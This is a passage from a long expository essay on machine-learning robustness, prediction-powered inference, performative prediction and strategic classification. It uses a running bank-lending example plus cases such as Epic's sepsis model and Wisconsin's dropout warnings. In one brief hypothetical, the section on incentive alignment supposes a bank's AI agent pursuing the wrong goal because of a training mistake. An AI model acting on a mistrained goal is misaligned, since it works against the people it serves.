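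According to TechTarget, Epic replied that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed, that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and that their threshold was low enough to flag many patients. The point about the 183 patients is fair, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts. But the choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

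The researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently from Epic, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not isolate the effect of using the model in a new setting. According to University of Michigan IHPI, Epic's developers had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A model can score well under Epic's definition by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor.

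Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence about robustness. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes one research team's results from nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The combined AUROC from three studies was 0.65. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several conditions, according to *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan IHPI). Epic's own range came from three sites, too few to show how much performance would vary across hundreds of hospitals.

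### Later sepsis models

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
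| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site, where the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score still means different things at different sites. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

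All four health systems had tuned the model before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not say how the untuned version would perform. They also tested the model while doctors were acting on its alerts, which may have affected whom doctors treated for infection, and therefore who counted as having sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) trained their own models using records of 216,536 intensive care stays from one Swiss and two American collections. Models moved to another collection without tuning had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.69, while models trained on all the local data scored between 0.70 and 0.77.

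Their results also separate the effect of moving a model from the difficulty of the new patients. One type of model scored 0.75 when they trained and tested it on the Swiss records, but the Swiss-trained model scored 0.61 on eICU, an American collection from many hospitals. The same type of model scored 0.70 on eICU when they trained it there. So about a third of the drop from 0.75 to 0.61 reflects patients who are harder to predict, and the rest reflects moving the model.

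Tranchellini and colleagues found that lightly tuning an imported model on local data consistently did worse than other methods, and that the best method depended on how much local data a hospital had. With a small amount, fully retraining the imported model was the most reliable. With a moderate amount, methods that explicitly adjust for differences between the two hospitals' data gave the steadiest gains.

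These studies measure predictions, not whether patients lived longer, but they show that a model's results at a hospital depend on that hospital's patients, procedures and data. A buyer therefore needs local measurements even for a model that has done well elsewhere.

### Correcting predictions with local measurements

Local measurements cost money, because someone has to establish the true answer in each case. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine a few of these measurements with many predictions. Jordan, a co-author, presents the method as a way to correct a global model with local knowledge. He gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is accurate overall, but treating its predictions as fact can give misleadingly narrow margins of error for kinds of protein that scientists have rarely measured.

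Suppose an analyst wants to know the mean of some quantity *Y*. She has a model's predictions *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) for *N* cases in which *Y* is unknown. For another *n* cases, she has both the prediction *f*(*Xⱼ*) and the true value *Yⱼ*. Her estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*Xⱼ*) − *Yⱼ*).

The estimate is the average prediction minus the average error. For large samples, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(*a*/*n* + *b*/*N*) on either side of the estimate, where *a* is the variance of the errors and *b* is the variance of the predictions.

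Say the bank suspects its new data feed and wants to know how often dormant store cards push an applicant over the three-debt line. It has an AI agent read 20,000 files, and the agent flags 12 percent of them. Clerks then check another 500 files, chosen at random, and find that the agent wrongly flagged 15 and missed 5. This is a net overcount of 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 2 = 10 percent. The variance of the errors is about 0.04 and that of the predictions about 0.11, which gives a margin of error of 1.8 points.

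If the bank had trusted the agent, it would have wrongly reported 12 percent, with a margin of less than half a point. The clerks' 500 files alone would also have given an estimate of 10 percent, but with a margin of 2.6 points. To get the margin down to 1.8 points without the agent, the clerks would have had to check more than 1,000 files.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but only when the data meet certain conditions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three: the checked and unchecked cases must come from the same population, the developers must not have trained the model on the checked cases, and the information the model needs must be available for every case.

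The bank's easiest mistake would be to check the wrong files. If clerks examined only the files of customers who complained, they would find far more store cards than in a random sample, and the formula would apply that error rate to everybody. To get a random sample for repayment, the bank would have to lend to some applicants it would otherwise refuse. Even then, its present model would not help, because predictions add information only if they vary with the outcome, and the model gives everyone with three or more debts the same score. After the correction, the estimate is just the default rate in the random sample.

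Another mistake is to measure a model's errors on its own training data. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with house prices predicted from satellite images. The errors looked too small, and the confidence intervals were too narrow. Inaccurate predictions do less damage. They leave the interval valid, but it can be wider than one based on the measurements alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. If the bank's agent flagged 12 percent of files at random, the margin would be 3.9 points instead of 2.6. *PPI++* avoids this widening by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

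A shift between the checked and unchecked cases is harder to handle. If clerks check only files from branches and most customers apply online, the bank can give more weight to the checked files that resemble online ones, provided that similar files have similar errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover some shifts like this, and *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more general treatment. If the feed changes again next month in a way that affects all files, weighting won't help, and the clerks would need to check a new sample.

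Even when the method works, it corrects an average and not the individual decisions behind it. The bank would learn that about 10 percent of applicants have a misleading debt count, but not which ones. That is enough reason to pause automatic refusals, but the bank would still have to repair the feed.

### A change in the law

Suppose a new law says that lenders may no longer refuse people because of how many debts they have. After it takes effect, the same kinds of people apply, with the same debts and the same chances of repaying. The distribution *Q* has not changed, so the worst-case loss is the same as before for every set *U*. Yet the bank now breaks the law 135 times in every 1,000 applications, and this change would not appear in the applications or the repayment records.

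A defender of robustness could reply that the law has changed the loss function, so the designer should also take the worst case over possible loss functions. Suppose each unlawful refusal adds 20 units of loss. Per 1,000 applications, the bank then loses 195 + 135 × 20 = 2,895 units under its rule, but only 500 if it approves everyone, from 50 bad loans. This calculation would reveal the danger if someone had thought of the law beforehand and assigned a loss to breaking it. But a bank that approved everyone in case such a law passed would lose 500 units instead of 195 until it did. Legislatures can also pass so many different laws that no designer could list them all.

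One could also describe some changes of meaning as changes in the outcome *Y*. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model, tuned on local records, on 198,494 encounters at one US health system. They scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. Under these definitions, 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 encounters involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively.

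Dutta and colleagues could measure the effect because a computer can apply all three definitions to existing records. A law that allows only "reasonable" refusals would not give the bank a definition that a computer could apply. Until regulators and courts had decided some cases, the bank would have few correct answers to test its model against. Prediction-powered inference would not help either, because it needs true values of *Y*, and even if the clerks checked 500 files without a mistake, they could still be applying the old law's criterion.

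The same thing can happen without a new law. Reinmund and colleagues note that child welfare workers may be most concerned about immediate danger to a child, while the tool they use predicts the long-term risk that someone will refer the family again. If an agency moved its priority from long-term to immediate risk, its records would look the same the next day, and the tool would predict long-term risk as accurately as before, even though the agency no longer wanted that prediction.

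In such cases, the designer should not even want robustness, because the bank's decisions should change when the law does, although they should stay the same when a clerk mistypes a number. Someone has to decide which changes the system should withstand and which it should respond to. That decision determines what belongs in *U*, so it cannot be settled by a calculation over *U*. At the bank, the first person to know about the new law will probably be a lawyer who has never seen the model. The engineers can prepare by recording which decisions depend on the number of debts and giving her a way to stop refusals based on that number on the day the law takes effect.

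## Predictions that change what they predict

Typing errors, recessions and new laws affect the bank's data from outside, but the bank's own predictions can change the data too. If the bank expects a group of borrowers to default often, it charges them more interest, and the higher payments push some of them into default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. The loan forecast is self-fulfilling because a higher forecast leads to more defaults. A traffic forecast can be self-negating because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it.

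Long before machine learning, economists argued about whether a forecast that affects its own outcome can be accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an influential forecast would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without jumps. Suppose the outcome is a percentage. When the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and when it is 100, the outcome cannot be higher. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast goes from 0 to 100, it must equal the forecast somewhere.

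### Stable and optimal forecasts

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest expected loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. Let *L*(θ, *Q*) be the model's expected loss on distribution *Q*. A stable model θₛ has the lowest loss on the data it produces:

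*L*(θₛ, *D*(θₛ)) ≤ *L*(θ, *D*(θₛ)) for every θ.

An optimal model θₒ has the lowest loss once each model's own effect on the data is counted:

*L*(θₒ, *D*(θₒ)) ≤ *L*(θ, *D*(θ)) for every θ.

Suppose the bank forecasts that θ percent of a group of borrowers will default and sets their interest rate accordingly, and that 10 + 0.5θ percent then default. The bank first forecasts 0, so it charges nothing extra for risk, and 10 percent default. Its analysts retrain the model, which now forecasts 10, and 15 percent default. With further retraining, the forecasts rise to 15, then 17.5, and eventually settle at 20, where 20 percent of borrowers default. The forecast is now accurate every year, although it has helped to double the default rate. Nothing in the bank's current records contradicts it, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

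In this case 20 is also the optimal forecast, because its error is zero. The two notions differ if outcomes vary. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. The default rate is 10 percent in good years, when high interest rates do no harm, and 10 + θ percent in bad years. The average is still 10 + 0.5θ, but the default rate now has a variance of θ²/4.

| Forecast | Defaults in a good year | Defaults in a bad year | Average defaults | Expected squared error |
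|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (stable) | 10% | 30% | 20% | 100 |
| 15 | 10% | 25% | 17.5% | 62.5 |
| 10 (optimal) | 10% | 20% | 15% | 50 |

The bank would have trouble keeping to the optimal forecast. At a forecast of 10 percent, the average default rate is 15 percent, so an auditor would call the forecast too low, and analysts who retrained the model would begin moving the forecast back towards 20 percent. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that anyone can check stability by refitting the model to the data it produces. An analyst would have to know how every other model would have performed in use to certify that a model is optimal.

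### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. For any two models, the distance between the distributions they produce is at most ε times the distance between their parameters. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least shifting needed to turn one into the other. In the loan example, raising the forecast by one point raises the default rate by half a point, so ε is 0.5.

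The other two symbols describe the loss function. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. When γ is large, the best model is clearly better than its neighbours, and a small change in the data will not move it far. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. When β is large, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

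Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 here. The forecast comes within one point of 20 after five rounds. With one-year loans, that takes five years, and the theorem assumes borrowers respond the same way throughout.

The condition fails if defaults rise faster than the forecast. Suppose the default rate is 10 + 1.5θ percent, up to a maximum of 100. The forecasts run 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, then reach 100, at which point every borrower defaults, as predicted. The forecast has no error, so it is both stable and optimal, despite the harm to borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to lower its loss. Learning means fitting current conditions better, and steering means moving people towards outcomes that fit the model better. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*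 (2025) also finds that minimising loss while accounting for the model's own effect shifts the outcomes. "Optimal" therefore refers only to what the loss function measures, and prediction error does not measure borrowers' welfare.

Retraining may also never settle on a forecast. Suppose the bank gives a group free debt counselling whenever it forecasts that more than 15 percent of them will default, and that 5 percent default with counselling and 20 percent without. A forecast of 20 percent then leads to 5 percent defaulting, and a forecast of 5 percent leads to 20 percent. A bank that retrains on the latest results alternates between these two forecasts forever, because no single forecast matches the default rate it produces.

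Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this problem by choosing at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the data the mixture produces, and they prove that standard learning algorithms generate stable mixtures however people respond. For example, the bank could set each forecast to the average of all past results. Its forecasts would be 0, 20, 12.5, 15, 16.25 and 14, and would then stay close to 15. The group would get counselling about a third of the time, and its default rate would average 15 percent. But the rate in each round would be either 5 or 20 percent, so every forecast near 15 would be wrong by about 5 or 10 points. The result removes a mathematical obstacle to stability, but stability is not a reason to withhold counselling about two-thirds of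 the time, when always providing it would keep the default rate at 5 percent.

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if ε is small enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε is within the range where retraining converges, between γ/2β and γ/β, and the resulting model has the highest loss once the model's own effect on the data is counted.

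### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools predict which students will drop out so that they can help them stay, and that help can make the predictions wrong. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

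The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. But the scores were too pessimistic, and more so for White students. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80 percent, scores were about 0.35 for White students and 0.6 for non-White students. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups were at equal risk.

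To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just on either side of a cut-off. The department gave the high-risk label to students with scores below roughly 0.755. Students at 0.754 and 0.756 are much alike except for the label, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label. Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, receiving a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

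The labels may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin data as showing a jump in graduation at the cut-off, but these intervals don't support so strong a claim. The design also measures only the effect of a label on students near the cut-off, and schools could see the scores of students on both sides of it. Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

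One reason for the weak result could be that schools did not act on many of the predictions. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should use the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Without those records, researchers cannot tell whether the help failed or was never given. Reinmund and colleagues describe a clearer case in health care. Clinicians rarely saw a tool's medical histories because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them, and ε is zero for a prediction that nobody reads.

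Perdomo and colleagues also argue that schools could have chosen students just as effectively without individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and students chosen using information about their schools and districts were at least as suitable for help. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be a much more actionable way to improve graduation rates. The reporter added that the state might then direct money or training to whole schools. The researchers assume that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying their argument to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

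A successful warning system would also look inaccurate. If every student labeled high-risk received effective help and graduated, an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would conclude that the system had been wrong about all of them. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies this conflict between changing the world and learning from it. It illustrates its mathematical results with records from Germany's public employment service, where a prediction of long unemployment makes a job-seeker more likely to get a training place, which may help them find work sooner. There is still little field evidence from 2025 and 2026, and neither this work nor the later discussion of Wisconsin establishes how much a prediction changes a person's prospects.

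### How far a platform can steer its users

Researchers have measured the effect of predictions much more precisely on websites, where outcomes arrive within seconds. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a platform's performative power as the most it could change its users' outcomes, on average, by switching to another action from a given set. It applies the definition to earlier research on search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21 percent.

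Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on search results. The European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and a central question in the case was how much a result's position affects traffic. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged each results page before the user saw it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, nearly all on Google.

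Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where a shopping box would normally appear, the first result lost 66 percent of its clicks when it moved down one place and also appeared alongside advertisements and boxes. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a move of two places.

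In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine used clicks to evaluate its ranking, almost any of these rankings would therefore appear nearly stable. The clicks did contain some information about quality, because Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than the other results did when moved there. But the experimenters could see this only because they had changed the order.

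A bank's power to steer its customers depends on their alternatives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple model in which firms lose all performative power once two of them offer interchangeable services. A borrower who can get a cheaper loan elsewhere doesn't have to suffer from one bank's pessimistic forecast. But if all the banks buy the same score, she will get the same forecast everywhere.

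### Estimating the response

A real bank would not know that defaults follow 10 + 0.5θ, which is the most practical objection to this theory. The bank can still retrain, but it cannot predict whether retraining will settle on a stable forecast or whether a different forecast would do less harm.

The bank could run an experiment in which it takes 4,000 similar borrowers and, at random, charges half of them as if the forecast were 18 percent and the other half as if it were 22 percent. On average, 19 percent of the first group and 21 percent of the second would default, and the bank would estimate that each extra point in the forecast adds 0.5 points to the default rate. But the 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.6, so the bank could not rule out that the forecast has no effect. With forecasts of 10 and 30 percent, the margin would shrink to about 0.12, but about 100 more people in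 the group charged more would default than at a forecast of 20 percent, and the bank would have picked that group by lot. About 100 fewer would default in the other group, but that would not help the borrowers who were harmed.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a less demanding method called "predicting from predictions". Analysts record each prediction along with the person's characteristics and the outcome, then treat the prediction as one more input to a model of the outcome. This can fail if the predictions followed smoothly and exactly from the characteristics. If the bank's forecast always rose with debt in the same way, analysts could not tell from its records whether indebted borrowers defaulted because of their debts or their interest rates. The method can work if the predictions were partly random, or if they came in separate steps, such as a few price bands. Wisconsin's cut-offs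 let researchers estimate the effect of predictions in a similar way, though only for students near a cut-off.

The bank could instead assume a formula for the response, such as a straight line, and estimate its slope. If the formula is wrong, more data cannot remove the resulting error, and a straight line would miss the jump caused by the counselling rule. Still, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that an imperfect formula can do better than none when data are scarce. Economists often derive the formula from what people want. This matters when applicants alter their data to pass.

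The remaining approach is to deploy different models and learn from each one. Methods from research on bandit problems, which concern choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown, can shorten the search. If the bank knows an upper limit on ε, the data from one model also limit how well or badly a similar model could do, so the bank can reject some models without trying them. But it first needs a way to find that limit, and each trial involves real borrowers and takes as long as their loans. In Wisconsin, the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade no later than 2015–16, because the state had to wait for them to graduate. Five rounds at that pace would take about 25 years.

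Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might solve the interest-rate problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate. A loan officer could then see that 10 percent of a group would default with no extra charge and 20 percent with the current charge, and the bank could choose openly between the two charges. This is probably the best first step, but the bank would still need evidence about what the same borrowers would do at a different rate.

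### Whether feedback is a form of robustness

One could treat feedback as a distribution shift caused by the model itself, and look for a model that performs acceptably on every distribution it might cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar method, which combines repeated retraining with worst-case optimisation to protect underrepresented groups.

In the loan example, a bank that relied on robustness alone would raise its own default rate. Forecasts between 0 and 100 can produce default rates between 10 and 60 percent. To minimise its worst squared error over that range, the bank would forecast the midpoint, 35. It would then charge interest to match, and 27.5 percent would default, compared with 20 percent at the stable forecast of 20. The bank would be preparing for default rates that only its own forecasts could cause.

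Robustness can account for feedback if the set of possible distributions depends on the forecast. If the set for each forecast contains only the distribution that the forecast produces, the worst-case loss is the same as the loss that defines an optimal model. But defining the sets this way requires the response function, which is the idea that feedback was supposed to add. Robustness and feedback also call for different diagnoses. After a rise in defaults, the bank needs to know whether a recession or its own prices caused it, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting changes caused by a model's own predictions as a separate problem.

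*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further and calls performativity the fundamental condition of all applied machine learning. It recommends continuous engagement with institutions instead of a search for equilibrium. The recommendation has some force, since a forecast can be stable and still ruin everyone. But the general claim about performativity is too strong, because the unprinted medical histories could hardly have changed any patient's outcome. The recommendation also doesn't specify what the bank should measure.

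Feedback is a good candidate for a core concept. Its definition covers loans, schools and search engines, and ε can be measured, though this takes resources. It also gives a designer something to change. If the bank's managers halved the forecast's effect on interest rates, and this halved its effect on defaults, the default rate would be 10 + 0.25θ percent and would settle at about 13 percent instead of 20. Feedback makes the work harder to divide, because analysts cannot judge the model without knowing how the pricing team uses it. Limiting how strongly prices may respond to the forecast would let the two teams work somewhat more separately, as a stated load does for the teams building a bridge. The analysts would still have to check the limit against borrowers' behavior, because managers control prices but not how borrowers respond to them.

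## Incentive alignment

Incentive alignment means that each party does best for itself by acting as the system's design requires. A borrower who defaults because the bank raised her interest rate changes the bank's data unintentionally, but people can also change it on purpose. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank counts open debts may hide one. The bank's suppliers and staff also have their own aims.

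A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into decisions and payments. Game theory starts with the rules and predicts what self-interested people will do. Jordan describes mechanism design as the inverse, in which the designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead people to it. A mechanism is incentive compatible if people do best by telling the truth or, more broadly, by making the choice the designer intended for someone in their position.

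Incentive alignment differs from what AI researchers usually call "alignment", which is training a model to behave as people want. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, observe that most of this work treats the task as maximising a reward, usually a single number, and overlooks users' own choices, such as which model to use. A system can have one kind of alignment without the other. The bank's AI agent might do exactly what the managers ask while the managers earn bonuses for loans that will fail after they have left. Or everyone at the bank might have good incentives, but the agent might pursue the wrong goal because of a mistake in its training.

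### Private information

As Jordan's account of economic thinking implies, more data of the same kind will not reveal to the bank what applicants know and have a reason to hide.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical records. Half have secure jobs, and 5 percent of them will default. The other half expect to lose their jobs, and 25 percent of them will default. The applicants know which group they are in, but the bank sees only the average default rate of 15 percent. A million more records of the same kind would only make its estimate of that average more precise. Asking applicants about their job prospects would not help either, because everyone would claim to be secure.

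The bank can learn more by offering a contract, which in Jordan's account is a menu of options. Suppose a borrower can either pay a fee of 10 units or pay a fee of 6 and leave a deposit of 40 that she loses if she defaults. A secure borrower expects the deposit option to cost 6 + 0.05 × 40 = 8, so she takes it. An insecure borrower expects it to cost 6 + 0.25 × 40 = 16, so she pays the fee of 10. Each borrower reveals her group by choosing what is best for herself. With these fees, the menu separates the groups only if the deposit is between 16 and 80 units, and it works only for people who have the money for a deposit.

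### Paying to pass

Studies have found that children with more books at home do better at school. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that if a school used this fact to select pupils, parents would soon buy books that go unread. They model the problem as a game in which an institution first publishes a rule for accepting people, and people then change their recorded features if acceptance is worth the expense or effort. The institution wants to judge people by their original features, so it has to choose a rule that takes their response into account.

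Suppose the bank converts its estimates into a score that is higher for safer applicants, and it wants to lend to people whose honest score is at least 600. A loan is worth 3 units to an applicant. Ten extra points cost 1 unit, perhaps paid to a firm that tidies up credit records, and don't make repayment more likely. If the cutoff is 600, applicants with honest scores between 570 and 600 will pay to pass.

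The bank therefore raises the cutoff by 30 points, to 630. Applicants with honest scores between 600 and 630 will now pay to reach it, while those below 600 would have to spend more than the loan is worth. The bank again lends to the people it wanted, but some of them now have to pay to qualify. The table assumes 100 applicants with honest scores between 570 and 600 and another 100 between 600 and 630, spread evenly.

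| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants accepted | Units spent by unqualified applicants | Units spent by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 150 | 0 |
| 615 | 50 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 630 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Applicants spend 150 units in every case, and the cutoff only determines which applicants spend them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, raising an institution's accuracy above what its original cutoff would give always increases this burden. It suggests that many institutions should choose a cutoff between the two extremes.

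If each unqualified borrower costs the bank 1 unit, moving from 600 to 615 saves the bank 50 units and costs qualified applicants 37.5. Moving from 615 to 630 saves the bank another 50 but costs qualified applicants another 112.5. The bank does not bear the applicants' costs, so it would choose 630. Someone who counted both the bank's savings and the applicants' costs would prefer 615 to either 600 or 630.

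Lenders often respond to gaming by keeping their formulas secret. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) describes credit-scoring formulas as closely guarded partly for this reason. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is unreliable because information leaks and outsiders can work out much of a rule from the decisions it produces. Secrecy also gives an advantage to people with inside knowledge.

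Another response is to rely more on features that are hard to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as some lenders' apps do, and tested this approach with 1,557 people in Kenya. They first paid participants to change particular habits, which showed how hard each one was to change. Participants found it easier to make more calls than to receive more, and they manipulated text messages more than calls. The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income.

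When participants learned how the rule worked, standard models performed an average of 23 percent worse. Models that accounted for how hard each habit was to fake performed only about 8 percent worse. This is fairly strong evidence that a designer can measure incentives and use the measurements, since the participants were trying to win real money. But people would have more reason to fake their habits to get a mortgage, and an AI agent that manages someone's phone and accounts could make many of these habits much easier to fake than they were in 2020.

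### Gaming and improvement

An applicant who raises her score by paying off her debts has become a safer borrower, so the bank should not discourage every response to its rule. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can encourage effort that the institution values.

One of their examples is a teacher who sees only test and homework marks. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, cheating adds more per hour than studying. But if both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so a student who wants the best grade will study.

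This works because studying is hard to replace. To get the same marks as from one hour of study, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, she would need just 20 minutes of each, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could persuade her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can produce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

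The bank can apply this by looking for measures that good financial habits improve together. Careful budgeting raises an applicant's savings and reduces her missed payments, while borrowing a friend's money for a day raises only her savings. But the bank would need to know what causes each measure to change. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) cites a proof that designing the best scoring rule is at least as hard as working out these causal relationships. Applicants may also misunderstand the rule, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds this possibility to the model.

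*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a version of the model with several rounds, in which real improvement carries over to the next round and gaming does not. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt this year still benefits next year, but one who borrows a friend's savings has to borrow them again. The institution can therefore encourage a wider range of good behaviour than it could with a single round.

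A rule can also discourage behaviour that is not gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's argument that if a child-welfare risk score counts a family's past use of public services, families may avoid food aid or public housing for fear of a high score.

Even gaming can improve a prediction. Suppose the reliable applicants whose dormant store cards put them over the three-debt line learn about the rule and close the cards. The new data feed will then record the same number of debts as the clerks did, and the model's estimate of 30 percent will be right again for those still over the line. The 40 applicants who would default have three real debts, so closing a store card doesn't help them. The bank would therefore make better decisions if it published its rule, though if it fixed the feed instead, customers wouldn't have to close their cards.

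### Statistical contracts

Companies that need a regulator's approval also have private information. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a drug company that pays for a trial and may sell its drug if the trial succeeds. Suppose the trial costs $10 million, and 5 percent of useless drugs pass by luck. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would earn only $5 million on average, less than the cost of the trial, so it would not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would earn $50 million on average, for a profit of $40 million.

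The statistical test is the same in both cases, but its results mean different things. In the $100 million case, only companies with effective drugs run trials. In the $1 billion case, if there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one and 80 percent of effective drugs pass, 56 percent of approved drugs would be useless. To remove the incentive to test useless drugs, the regulator would have to cut their pass rate to 10/1,000, or 1 percent, at which point a company testing one would only break even.

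Bates and colleagues generalise this with what they call a statistical contract. The company chooses a reward function *f* from a menu, pays a cost *C* for the trial, obtains data *Z*, and may then earn up to *f*(*Z*). The contract is incentive-aligned if no company can expect to profit from a useless product:

E[*f*(*Z*)] ≤ *C* whenever the product is useless.

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis, in this case the hypothesis that the product is useless. It is a function *e*(*Z*) that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true:

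E[*e*(*Z*)] ≤ 1 whenever the product is useless.

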